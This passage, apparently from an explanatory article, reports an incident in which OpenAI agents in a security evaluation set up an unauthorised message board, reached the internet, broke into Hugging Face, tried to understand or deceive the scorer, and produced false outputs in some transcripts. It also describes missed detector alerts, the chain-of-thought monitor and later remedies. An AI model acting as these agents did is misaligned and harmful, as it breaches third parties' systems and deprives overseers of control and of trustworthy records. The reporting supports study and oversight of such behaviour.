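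The test also had faults. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no valid solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Many agents kept trying to solve tasks like these. Besides lowering a score, an impossible task may therefore push a persistent agent towards forbidden methods.

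METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained an answer, but after reading the benchmark's published paper, they believed that it would. They therefore spent days trying to understand or deceive the supposed check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

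METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions but agrees that the agents' beliefs about the scorer prolonged the attack. Either way, the scorer would have accepted answers that agents got by cheating, so a pass was weak evidence of skill even before the attack.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. According to METR, they succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, helps reconcile these accounts in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators did not see agents change the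 original stored record, but some transcripts contained false outputs that agents had produced deliberately.

METR's investigation also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

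### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's detectors raised alarms before the attack. According to the technical report, responders traced an alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, but it resumed security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

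Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A third alert, on 19 July, led to the investigation that established the connection a day later. The response to the June alert had failed even though the detector worked. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had also seen agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The leaders handling the response in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

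OpenAI already had another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it raised no alarm here because it had not been applied to the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

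That estimate probably overstates the monitor's effectiveness. OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect something new. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it does not independently confirm the estimate. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

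OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training by trial and error and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, but causes some needless interruptions. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, like the anomalies engineers inject to test a detector. To address impossible tasks, it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

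The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. They would find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.
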